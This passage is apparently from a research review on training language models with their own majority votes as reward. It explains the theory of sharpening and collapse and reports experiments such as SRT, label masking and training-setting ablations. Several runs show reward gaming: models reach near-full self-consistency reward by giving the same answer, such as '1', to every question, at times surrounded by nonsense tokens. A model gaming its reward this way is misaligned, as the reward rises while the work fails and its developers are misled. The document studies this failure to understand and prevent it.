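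Filtering on agreement alone also doesn't account for how many votes the second most common answer gets. If five of ten answers match, the other five could all be different or all be the same. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, also require the leading answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the next. They keep a record of the solver's recurring errors and use it to guide the challenger towards questions that target those errors.

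Label accuracy was measured against reference answers from a stronger model, which people had checked and corrected. Labels from an 8-billion-parameter solver trained without the error record or the runner-up condition were 83% accurate in round one and 65% in round five. A solver trained with the error record reached 72% on the same round-five questions, and adding the runner-up condition raised this to 75%. All three solvers answered the same questions, so the gains reflect better solvers. These figures don't measure label accuracy on the questions that the new filter kept.

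### Questions without a correct answer

The challenger can also divide the solver's votes by writing a question that has no definite answer. Huang and colleagues expected their filter to remove many such questions, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous. In *Questioning the Questions* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues found that the filter made the problem worse. They ran R-Zero for five rounds and used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to judge whether 200 questions from each round were valid. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Among the round-five questions that passed the filter, it was 27.6%. Perhaps valid questions more often produce the strong agreement that the filter rejects, while ambiguous or contradictory ones produce the moderate agreement that it accepts.

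An invalid question cannot have a correct label, however capable the solver is. Some of the fall in label accuracy may therefore come from invalid questions, in which case measurements on questions the model wrote itself overstate how quickly voting gets worse on valid ones.

The filter can still be worth having. When Huang and colleagues removed it, R-Zero's average score fell from 49.1% to 47.4% on mathematics and from 31.2% to 26.7% on general reasoning. Excluding questions that are far too easy or too hard may help more than the higher share of invalid questions hurts, at least in early rounds when most questions are valid.

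Li and colleagues tested how invalid questions affect training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on two sets of 1,273 questions that shared 766 valid ones. One set also contained 507 invalid questions, and the other contained GPT-5.6 Sol's repaired versions of them, which were intended to keep the difficulty the same. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks was 46.2% before training, 49.9% after training with the repaired questions, and 46.5% after training with the invalid ones, so the invalid questions cancelled most of the gain.

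The questions also became repetitive. In round five, three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample of 200. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares wording, so it split the most common type into 22 groups. If the solver's most frequent answer is wrong for one of these types, the same error can recur across much of the training set.

When Li and colleagues continued R-Zero for ten rounds, its average score ended 11.6 points below the untrained model's. Their own version, which first trains the solver to recognize invalid questions and also checks for repeated problem types, ended 5.8 points above the untrained model's score. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) also found, in *J-Zero*, that R-Zero got worse after two rounds.

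Similar problems arise when the labels do not come from a vote. *False Frontiers* (2026) studies search agents in which one model turns documents into questions and answers, and another, the solver, trains on them. As training went on, the two models agreed on wrong answers more often, and the training signal rose with these false agreements. One cause is that the solver had already learned from labels based on the same documents, so it could repeat errors in those labels and appear to confirm them. The paper instead scores each question with a solver that has never trained on labels from the same source. This raised final accuracy by 8.8 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter model.

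### Where high agreement misleads

Accepting only labels with high agreement improves their accuracy on average. *MILES* (2026) reports that high-agreement labels from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini were more accurate than votes on all the questions, on every benchmark it tested. Zhang and colleagues found a similar improvement in the 20% of votes with the highest agreement, but many of those votes were still wrong.

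*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a positive correlation between agreement and a correct majority in all twelve settings it examined, but never above 0.6. When at least 80% of a model's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 50% of the time for a smaller "nano" model. GPT-4.1 reached that level of agreement more often than the other models in the comparison, but its greater consistency did not mean its answers were more reliable.

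High agreement is misleading when a model repeats the same mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors on one set of trivia questions and one set of science questions. For each question, they generated one response by always picking the model's most probable token, then sampled 15 more. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 responses were wrong and had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

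Larger models therefore make fewer mistakes, but voting can fix a smaller share of them. In a hypothetical example, a small model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and gives the same wrong answer every time on 10 of them, while a larger model gets 20 wrong and repeats the same wrong answer on 10 of those. The share of errors that voting cannot fix is a quarter for the small model and half for the larger one.

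These results may not carry over exactly to mathematics. Tan and colleagues studied recall of facts, where a false belief can produce the same answer every time, while a long calculation can go wrong in more ways. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which produces more uniform responses than the 1.0 used in R-Zero. However, their definition of a self-consistent error leaves out many errors that matter for voting. For example, it excludes a wrong answer with 12 of 16 votes, which would still win the vote.

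Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could distinguish self-consistent errors from correct answers. One method measures how much the responses vary in meaning. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that differed between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54, near or below chance, for self-consistent errors. This drop was almost inevitable because they had selected errors on which the responses did not vary. Methods based on token probabilities and small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations also performed much worse on self-consistent errors, though the classifiers remained well above chance.

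Answers with the same level of agreement can be less accurate on hard questions than on easy ones. Suppose a model is unanimously wrong on 10 questions in each of two sets of 100. On the easy set it is also unanimously right on 60, so one in seven of its unanimous answers is wrong. On the hard set it is unanimously right on only 10, so half of its unanimous answers are wrong. An agreement threshold chosen on easy questions could therefore admit a much higher proportion of errors on hard ones. Consistent with this, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* found that neither agreement nor token entropy, measured on a few samples, could identify the hard science problems on which voting would help.

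Repeated errors are often specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama-3.1-70B is five times larger and may have known more of the answers, so models of similar ability could share more of their errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data, or biases from later training, might cause these errors, but they tested neither explanation.

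## What theory predicts when agreement is rewarded

A wrong label does more harm in training than in a single vote, because the update makes the winning answer more probable and therefore more likely to win again. He et al. analyzed this feedback on a single question and found that, under their assumptions, the model ends up giving its initial majority answer every time, whether or not that answer is correct. Their result doesn't explain why some models end up giving the same answer to every question. A theory that explains this has to include how training on one question changes the answers to others.

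### How one update changes the odds

Reinforcement learning on language models usually balances two aims, raising the reward and keeping the model close to a reference model, which is often an earlier version of itself. He and colleagues start from the standard way of writing this down for a question $x$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

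Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r$ is the reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and is zero when the two are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so when $\beta$ is small, the objective depends mostly on the reward.

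This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means $\pi=\pi^{*}$.

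With a self-consistency reward, the optimum multiplies the probability of every response that matches the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others alone, and then rescales everything. If $p_{\text{maj}}$ is the total probability of the majority answer before the update, and $p'_{\text{maj}}$ its probability afterwards, then

$$\frac{p'_{\text{maj}}}{1-p'_{\text{maj}}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_{\text{maj}}}{1-p_{\text{maj}}}.$$

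A full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The probabilities of all the other answers shrink by a common factor, so if the correct answer came second, it shrinks in the same proportion as the rest.

Suppose $\beta=1$, a wrong answer has 40% of the probability, the correct answer has 30%, and the rest is scattered. Each full update multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 2.72:

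| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | over 99% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 96% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 76% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% | 43% |

If the correct answer had started at 40% and the wrong one at 30%, the correct answer would have risen to 93% by the same arithmetic.

The growth compounds because He and colleagues restart each update from the current model. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model and the same answer kept winning, every update would have the same optimum, and the wrong answer's probability would stop at 64%. In practice, a fixed reference may offer little protection, because researchers often choose a very small $\beta$. Shafayat and colleagues set the corresponding coefficient to 0.001 in most of their runs. At that value, the optimum multiplies the winning answer's odds by $e^{1000}$, so even one full update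 would leave almost no probability for any other answer.

### Convergence to the first majority answer

He and colleagues state a theorem about repeating these updates. Assuming that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step, they conclude that this probability converges to 1, with the remaining gap shrinking geometrically at a rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step. In the limit, the model gives only responses that end in the initial majority answer, in the same relative proportions as before training.

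A rise at every step is not enough for this conclusion. A probability could go from 40% to 50%, 55%, 57.5% and so on, halving its distance to 60% each time, and rise forever without ever passing 60%.

The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger assumption, that every real update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full optimum. If $\eta_k$ is the fraction that step $k$ covers, $p_k$ is the probability of the majority answer, and $g_k=1-p_k$ is the remaining gap, then

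$$g_{k+1}=g_k\left(1-\eta_k\,\frac{(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p_k}{1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p_k}\right).$$

The fraction that multiplies $\eta_k$ grows as $p_k$ grows, so it never drops below its starting value. As long as $\eta_k$ stays above a positive minimum, the gap shrinks by at least a fixed percentage at every step, so the probability converges to 1. One inequality in the published proof is reversed, but using the fraction's starting value as the bound repairs the argument.

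The stated rate also requires every update to reach the full optimum. As $p_k$ approaches 1, the factor in brackets approaches $1-\eta_k(1-e^{-1/\beta})$, which equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ only when $\eta_k=1$. Real training takes one small gradient step and then collects new votes. With $\beta=1$ and steps that each cover 1% of the distance to the optimum, the gap eventually shrinks by about 0.6% per step, while full updates would shrink it by 63%.

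The claim about the final mix of responses also depends on the idealized update, which multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by the same factor. A gradient step on a neural network does not necessarily do this. For example, it could favour short solutions over long ones that reach the same answer.

The other assumption, that the majority answer never changes, is reasonable when one answer has a clear lead and the group is large, but doubtful near the competence boundary. In the earlier example, the correct answer has 34% and a rival has 31%, so the rival can easily win the first vote. With $\beta=1$, one full update would then raise the rival to 55% and cut the correct answer to 22%, so chance would decide which answer training reinforces. With smaller updates, later votes could reverse the first, so the outcome would depend on a series of early votes.

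He and colleagues tested the theorem by training on four randomly chosen problems from MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, one problem at a time. On each problem, the majority answer stayed the same throughout training. Its share of the rollouts started between 7% and 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and reached between 98.5% and 99.8% by step 50. These results support the predicted direction and limit, but the rise was not steady. On all four problems, the majority's share jumped by roughly 40 to 50 points between steps 15 and 20. The test used 1,024 rollouts per vote, which makes a change of majority unlikely, while the paper's ordinary training runs used eight.

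If every question behaved this way, independently of the others, the model would end with pass@1 at 100% on questions whose initial majority was correct and 0% on the rest. Its average pass@1 on the training questions would then equal the accuracy of its initial labels. In the earlier hypothetical set of two-answer questions, the model is right 60% of the time on 70% of the questions and 40% of the time on the others. With many samples per vote, training would raise its pass@1 from 54% to about 70%. If the proportions were swapped, training would lower pass@1 from 46% to about 30%. Pass@k would end equal to pass@1, because every rollout for a question would give the same answer.

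Certainty-based rewards have a similar effect. Suppose the reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. The optimum is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$, so with $\beta=1$ a full update squares every probability before rescaling, and a response that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. Unlike voting, which favours the most frequent answer, this reward favours the most probable single response. He et al. write most of the rewards in this family in one general form and conclude that all of them sharpen the model's initial preferences.

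### Unanimous and fully split groups

The derivation above uses raw rewards, whereas GRPO uses advantages. This changes the result most at extremes such as a unanimous group, where every advantage is zero and the question contributes no gradient through its reward. If the agreed answer is wrong, the reward on that question neither reinforces the error further nor corrects it.

At the other extreme, eight rollouts give eight different answers. Each has one vote, so the rule for breaking ties picks the label. One rollout gets a reward of 1 and seven get 0, for a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. The chosen rollout's advantage is

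$$\frac{1-0.125}{\sqrt{0.125\times 0.875}}\approx +2.65,$$

and the others get about −0.38 each. This is the largest advantage that a vote among eight can produce, and the votes provide no reason to prefer the rollout that receives it. If one of the eight is correct and the program breaks ties at random, the correct rollout has one chance in eight of a large reward and seven in eight of a small penalty.

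With random tie-breaking, these cancel out on average, since $\tfrac{1}{8}\times 2.65-\tfrac{7}{8}\times 0.38\approx 0$. Any single update still pushes the model towards an arbitrary answer, which is then slightly more likely to win the next vote. Questions far too hard for the model are the most likely to produce fully split groups, so they can add a lot of noise to training.

### One answer to every question

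A model can earn full reward by settling on a separate answer for each question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same response to every question also produces perfect agreement, so it too is an optimal solution under the self-consistency reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem.

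A model earns the maximum reward of 1 if it always answers correctly, if it has a different wrong answer for each question and always repeats it, or if it answers 0 to every question. The reward alone therefore can't determine which of these behaviors training produces. Shafayat and colleagues expect training to produce the constant answer when it is easier to learn than the task.

Zhang and colleagues blame the problem on rewards that depend only on final answers. Their method, CoVo, also scores the reasoning. At each intermediate step, it measures the probability the model assigns to each answer that appeared in the group. A response gets a higher reward if most of its steps favour its final answer, and a lower one if a late step still favours a different answer.

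This may help to separate good reasoning from bad while the rollouts disagree, but the formula by itself doesn't prevent the model from giving the same answer to every question. If every rollout ends in 0, there is no other answer for any step to support, so every response gets the highest consistency score. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on questions where the rollouts give several different answers, and they add an exploration bonus to keep the responses varied.

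The single-question theorem cannot explain why a model would give the same answer to every question either. If the initial majority answer is 72 on one question and 15 on another, the theorem predicts that the model will converge to those answers. For the model to converge to 0 on both, the majority answer would have to change on each question, but the theorem assumes it never changes. The theorem also does not account for the number of questions, although He and colleagues found that training on 128 or fewer stayed stable while training on 512 or more did not.

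To explain this difference, Shafayat and colleagues conjectured that on a small test set, such as the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon settles on an answer to each problem, so the votes become unanimous and the gradient disappears. On a large set, they suggested, the model keeps encountering new questions with split votes, so training keeps rewarding agreement until the model finds a simple strategy that produces it on every question.

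### How questions influence one another

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, expresses a similar idea mathematically. A model answers $N$ questions, each with two possible answers, + and −. It answers + to question $i$ with probability $p_i$. The log-odds $z_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$ is positive when the model leans towards + and negative when it leans towards −.

The first ingredient is the average push that a vote gives to one question. With three rollouts and GRPO, a unanimous group gives none. A group that splits two to one moves the log-odds towards its majority by the same amount whatever $p$ is. A split in favour of + has probability $3p^2(1-p)$, and a split in favour of − has probability $3p(1-p)^2$. The average push is therefore proportional to the difference between them:

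$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is zero when $p$ is one half, because the two kinds of split are equally likely. It shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, because almost every group is unanimous. In between, it points towards the answer the model already gives more often. Ding mostly uses a simpler algorithm without GRPO's normalization, but with three rollouts this changes only the speed.

The second ingredient is a parameter that all the questions share:

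$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ affects only question $i$, while $v$ moves every question towards the same answer, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a preference for a certain format, for short answers or for one particular number. Training on any question changes both its own $u_i$ and the shared $v$, so on average

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

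where $\eta$ is the step size and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all questions. The first term is the single-question sharpening from before. It becomes slower as $N$ grows, because each question comes up less often. The second term does not slow down, because whichever questions come up, they all move $v$.

If half of the questions lean towards + and half lean equally strongly towards −, the pushes on $v$ cancel. Sampling noise will upset this balance slightly, and the theory predicts whether the imbalance grows. For a small shift $w$ of all questions towards one answer,

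$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\eta\lambda^2\langle F'(z)\rangle\,w,$$

where $F'$ is the slope of $F$. The shift grows when the average slope is positive. With three rollouts and equally confident questions, that means the model's preferred answer has a probability between 50% and about 79%.

Whether a small shift towards one answer grows or shrinks depends on the model's confidence. Suppose the preferred answer has a probability of 60% on every question, and a small shift adds two percentage points to + everywhere. Questions that lean towards + rise to 62%, where the push $F$ is about 0.057, while those that lean towards − fall to 58%, where it is about 0.039. The push towards + is stronger, so the shift grows. If the preferred answers start at 90%, the same shift produces 92% and 88%, with pushes of about 0.062 and 0.080. The push towards − is then stronger, so the balance returns.

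### Why more questions can cause collapse

A growing shift does not always lead the model to give the same answer to every question, because the model is also becoming more confident in its separate answer to each one. Once that confidence has passed 79% on most questions, the shift starts to shrink. Whether collapse occurs depends on how large the shift has grown by then.

Dividing the growth rate of the shift by the rate of sharpening removes time from the calculation. If $a$ is the initial size of the log-odds and $F^{*}\approx 0.096$ is the largest value of $F$, the shift grows by a factor of $e^{\Lambda}$ before the questions become confident, where

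$$\Lambda=\lambda^2 N\,\ln\frac{F^{*}}{F(a)}.$$

The number of questions appears in this formula because a larger training set takes longer to sharpen, which gives the shift more time to grow. If the initial imbalance has size $\delta$, collapse begins at roughly

$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\ln\big[F^{*}/F(a)\big]}$$

questions. Doubling the strength of the shared parameter should cut this number to about a quarter. A model with higher starting entropy, meaning one whose answers are closer to evenly split, should collapse on fewer questions.

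Ding checked these predictions in simulations that included random sampling and actual votes. The initial majority was correct on 80% of the questions. With $\lambda=0.1$ and preferred answers that started at 62%, the threshold was about 536 questions. With far fewer questions, accuracy stayed near 80%. With many more, every question converged to the same answer, so accuracy fell to 50% while the reward approached 1. Near the threshold, identical settings led to collapse in some runs but not others, depending on early sampling noise.

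The threshold rose with initial confidence, from 189 questions when preferred answers started at 54% to 8,740 when they started at 75%. When they started above 79%, no question's preferred answer changed in any run, even on very large sets. A set with mixed confidence levels could still collapse. When 30% of the questions started at 57% and the rest at 88%, the threshold was about 14,700.

More rollouts per question helped only moderately. Under GRPO, going from 3 to 16 raised the threshold from about 550 questions to about 1,560. With Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, the threshold was about nine times as high as with plain gradient descent at the same $\lambda$. Shafayat and colleagues trained with a variant of Adam, so the simulated thresholds are not estimates for a run like theirs.

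Training on one question can also protect others from collapse. If learning to answer one question more confidently makes the model more confident in the different answers it already gives to others, all the questions leave the unstable range sooner. The theory predicts that when this effect is strong enough relative to the shared push, collapse does not occur, however many questions there are. Simulations matched this prediction for sets of up to 32,768 questions.

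### Removing the shared direction

Ding then tested the explanation on small neural networks. Each question consisted of six digits, and the networks had to decide whether the first three added up to more than the last three. Brief training with correct labels brought them to 82–92% accuracy. After that, they trained on majority votes alone, with three rollouts per question.

One version of the network could shift its answers to all questions in the same direction. The other, the antisymmetric version, ran the network on each question twice, the second time with the question's two halves swapped, and output the first result minus the second. Any change that shifted both results equally cancelled out, so this version could not shift all its answers together. In some runs, Ding restored that ability by adding an adjustable bias to the output. A run counted as collapsed if more than three quarters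 of the training questions ended with the same answer.

| Antisymmetric network | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|
| No shared bias | 0 of 168 |
| Weak shared bias | 132 of 168 |
| Stronger shared bias | 335 of 336 |

The result in the first row is partly a consequence of the network's design. Swapping the halves of a question always reverses its answer, so it cannot give the same answer to every possible question. The comparison with the other rows is better evidence, because adding one shared bias parameter brought collapse back while the rest of the network and the training method stayed the same. A stronger bias caused collapse more often.

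The plain network collapsed more often when trained on more questions, as predicted. One version never collapsed in six runs with 16 questions, but collapsed in all six with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3, which makes the answers less certain at the start, raised the number of collapses from 29 to 37 out of 42 for one network and from 17 to 38 for another.

The theory was much less successful at predicting individual cases. Ding measured the coupling between questions in each network before training on votes, and used a simulation to predict how often that network would collapse. The predictions ranked runs by risk fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87. But they correctly identified whether most runs in a given setting would collapse only 71% of the time, slightly worse than the 73% from always predicting collapse. Nearly all the errors were collapses the simulation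 failed to predict. In the most confident plain network, the theory predicted essentially no growth of the shared shift, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

Part of the reason is that the theory treats the coupling as fixed, but it changes as a network learns. In one antisymmetric network, the protective coupling fell to about a sixth of its initial strength within the first pass through the data. The coupling changed much less in the plain networks, so their unexpected collapses must have another cause. Ding suggests chance imbalances in small training sets, or other shared directions that the simplified model leaves out.

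Other shared directions did reduce accuracy in a further experiment, in which Ding rewarded the plain network for keeping the two answers balanced overall. A strong enough bonus stopped the network from giving every question the same answer, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The network had become confident in an arbitrary rule that gave + to about half of the questions and − to the rest. Collective failure can therefore occur even when a model's answers vary.

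These experiments did not include a pretrained language model, and a mathematics question can have thousands of possible answers rather than two. Collapse began at a similar value of $\Lambda$ in simulations with up to six answers per question, but on most mathematics questions an answer such as 0 may never appear among the rollouts, and a vote cannot reward an answer that no rollout gives. Updates on other questions would first have to make 0 probable enough to appear. Whether shared parameters in a large model have this effect, and at what number of questions, remains to be measured.

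## Training runs that varied difficulty, labels, data and model

Many language models with billions of parameters, if trained on their own votes for long enough, fail much as Ding's small networks did. The reward rises towards its maximum while the model comes to give the same answer to different questions. In the most direct test of the cause, removing the wrong labels prevented the decline. Other runs show that the number of different questions, the training settings and the starting model also affect when collapse happens, or whether it happens during the run.

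### SRT on three training sets

Shafayat and colleagues ran SRT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-specialized model, with 16 questions per step and 32 rollouts per question. They trained separately on three datasets and repeated each run with true labels for comparison. They measured average pass@1 on three benchmarks not used for training: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

| Training set | Questions | Steps in one pass | Result with voted labels |
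|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problems, 1983–2023 | 919 | about 57 | Similar to true labels for ten passes |
| MATH | 12,000 | 750 | Similar to true labels at first, collapse after more than two passes |
| DAPO | 17,398 | about 1,090 | Peak at about 400 to 600 steps, then collapse |

Early in training, voted labels worked about as well as true labels on all three sets, and at their peak they roughly doubled the untrained model's score. On DAPO, which the researchers describe as the hardest of the three, the score with voted labels peaked at about 75% of the level that true labels eventually reached, then fell sharply while the score with true labels kept improving. The peak came about halfway through the first pass through the questions, so repeated training on the same wrong labels cannot explain the decline.

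The self-consistency reward and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model both jumped when the score began to fall. After 1,200 steps the model answered 1 to every question, usually with a few meaningless tokens around it. Its entire response to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. The reward depends only on the boxed answer, so once all the rollouts agreed on 1, nothing in the reward favoured sensible text before it. The sharpening theorem does not predict the meaningless text, because in its idealized update the responses that end in the winning answer keep their relative probabilities.

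Shafayat and colleagues hypothesized that harder sets cause earlier collapse, since the run on DAPO collapsed well before the run on the easier MATH set. But the two sets also differ in size and in the source of their questions. The run on the AIME set did not collapse, even though that set consists of competition problems. However, ten passes through it take only about 570 steps, roughly the point at which the DAPO run peaked, so a longer run might have collapsed too.

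Shafayat and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model without the specialized mathematical training. Training stayed stable on MATH, gave mixed results on the AIME problems and collapsed on DAPO.

### The easiest third of DAPO

To vary difficulty within a single set, the researchers ranked the DAPO questions by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model answered them correctly in 32 attempts, and kept the easiest third, about 5,800 questions. For a second selection, which needs no answer key, they ranked the questions by the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. Three passes through a third of the set take as many steps as one pass through all of it.

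Neither run collapsed, and both reached scores comparable to training on all of DAPO with true labels. Qwen3-14B-Base also stayed stable on these subsets, even though the questions were chosen using the smaller model's answers.

The SRT experiments come closest to isolating difficulty here, but the easy subsets differ from the full set in two other ways. They contain a third as many distinct questions, and the comparison run used the full set instead of a random third. They also produce much more agreement. On the subset chosen by accuracy, the model's reward quickly rose to about 0.9, so about nine in ten rollouts matched the vote. Shafayat and colleagues think this left the model too little signal to discover the constant answer in the time available, and they note that collapse could still occur with more training.

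So easy questions may have helped because their labels were more often correct, because they slowed training, or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since questions to which the model usually gives the same answer tend to have more accurate labels and a weaker training signal.

### Labels fixed in advance

In another run, the researchers took majority-vote labels from the untrained model and kept them fixed throughout training, rewarding the model for agreeing with them. Training became much more stable, and the model performed about as well as with SRT.

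The stored labels came from the same untrained model that starts an SRT run, so they should have contained about as many errors as SRT's first labels. Labels with that many errors therefore don't necessarily cause collapse. The two methods differ in how they reward a constant answer. A model that answers 1 to every question is rewarded under stored labels only when the stored label happens to be 1, but under SRT it gets the full reward on every question because its own votes have changed all the labels to 1.

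Keeping the labels fixed also prevents them from improving along with the model, and that improvement is the main argument for voting again at every step. If many labels had improved this way, SRT should have scored clearly higher than training on stored labels before SRT collapsed. The similar scores suggest that the benefit was small in these runs.

A simpler precaution is to stop training before the decline. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 questions, and used the score on them to decide when to stop. Scores peaked at nearly the same step on every benchmark, so the model saved at that point was close to its best on all of them. This still requires a small set of questions with known answers.

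### Removing the wrong labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested the effect of wrong labels directly. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters for two passes through DAPO, with eight rollouts per question, and compared three ways of labelling the questions:

- true labels from the answer key;
- voted labels;
- voted labels with the wrong ones masked, so that a question whose vote was wrong had a weight of zero in the update.

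The third version needs the answer key to determine which votes to mask, so it is a diagnostic experiment and could not be used on unlabelled questions. Performance rose and then deteriorated rapidly with ordinary voted labels, but stayed stable when the wrong labels were masked. In the unmasked runs, label accuracy was already falling before performance dropped sharply, as one would expect if wrong votes were reinforcing themselves. The same pattern appeared with Phi-4-mini-instruct, a model from a different family.

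Masking is the strongest evidence that wrong labels cause the decline, because it changed little else. It stopped wrong labels from affecting the model, and the collapse went away. The model still trained on the same set of questions with the same settings, and still voted on them at every step. By contrast, the easy-subset runs changed difficulty, set size and agreement together, and the fixed-label run removed both the feedback and the possibility of better labels.

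Masking also worked without teaching the model the answers to hard questions. In the earlier example, where 72 wins the vote but 68 is correct, masking gives all eight rollouts an advantage of zero, which removes the push towards 72 without adding one towards 68.

Masking shows that the decline in these runs depends on wrong labels, but it doesn't show whether the damage comes from questions that were too hard for the model at the start or from errors that training introduced later. On every question that remains after masking, the vote gives the same rewards as the answer key, so a constant answer can no longer take over. If the model began to answer 1 everywhere, the mask would remove nearly every question, and the unanimous groups on the rest would have no effect. Masking also reduces the amount of data behind each update, and a run that masked the same number of questions at random would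 show how much that contributes to the result.

In a separate experiment on buying labels, correcting a limited number of wrong votes chosen at random did not prevent collapse. This makes it less likely that any modest reduction in wrong labels would have had the same effect as masking them all.

Instability may also have causes other than wrong labels. When Wang and colleagues gave wrongly labelled questions almost no weight instead of none, most models did about as well as with true labels. But Phi-4-mini still tended to collapse, as it did in their ordinary GRPO runs.

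Voting also hurt performance before any collapse. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, apparently from the best point in each run, since the stated aim of the work is to maximize the performance of the best saved model.

| Model | Before training | Voted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9% | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7% | 32.0% | 41.1% |
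| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4% | 36.5% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 15.6% | 26.3% | 30.1% |

Training on majority-vote labels produced 58% to 74% of the gain from true labels. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference was modest on MATH-500, where it scored 76% with voting and 84% with true labels, but large on AIME 2025, where it scored 8% and 21%. The model trained on the same questions in both cases, so the comparison shows how voting affects performance on hard test questions, not the effect of training on hard questions. It suggests that voting mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

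Voting fell further behind true labels when the training questions were much harder for the model. Wang and colleagues also used logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who. Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 2% of the puzzles with three people before training, 11% after training on votes and 40% after training on true labels. Voting achieved less than a quarter of the gain from true labels, compared with 70% for the same model on mathematics. The comparison is loose, because the logic runs used different data and settings, and some of the initial failures may have been unreadable answers instead of wrong ones. But it fits the expectation that voting helps little when the model starts out almost always wrong.

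### Training settings

If collapse came from badly chosen settings, better engineering might fix it. He and colleagues checked this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, using 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question. In their main comparison, voting at first matched or beat true labels on three benchmarks. Its reward then kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark scores fell. They changed one setting at a time:

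| Change | Effect with voted labels |
|---|---|
| 16 rollouts instead of 8 | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 32 rollouts instead of 8 | Collapse within 180 steps |
| Updates on one question at a time instead of 64 | Collapse within 20 steps |
| Sampling temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 instead of 1.0 | Unstable label accuracy |
| Sampling temperature of 1.2 instead of 1.0 | Longer stability, lower peak |
| A penalty for moving away from the original model ($\beta = 0.005$) | Collapse about 40 steps later |

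Adding rollouts reduces the variation that comes from sampling a finite number of them, but it did not protect this model. This is surprising because more rollouts delayed collapse in Ding's simulations. He et al. argue that a larger group of rollouts strengthens the push towards the majority answer, but their theorem does not imply this, because the number of rollouts does not appear in their formula for a full update.

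The result for updates on one question at a time has two possible explanations. The program collects rollouts for 64 questions and then makes 64 separate updates, so most updates use votes from an earlier version of the model. He et al. attribute the result to these outdated rewards. But the program also makes 64 updates per step instead of one, which adds up to 1,280 over 20 steps. The extra updates alone could make the collapse happen sooner.

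He et al. combined all the settings that had improved stability, but the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or nearly four passes through DAPO. They conclude that the rise and fall may be a fundamental limitation of this kind of reward. The evidence is good for this model and dataset, but it covers only the settings they tried, and with eight rollouts or fewer the model had remained stable for a full pass.

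Step counts from different experiments are not directly comparable. By step 1,000 this model had trained on 64,000 questions, counting repeats, whereas the SRT run on DAPO peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. The two experiments used different models, algorithms and numbers of rollouts, and any of these could explain the difference.

### The number of different questions

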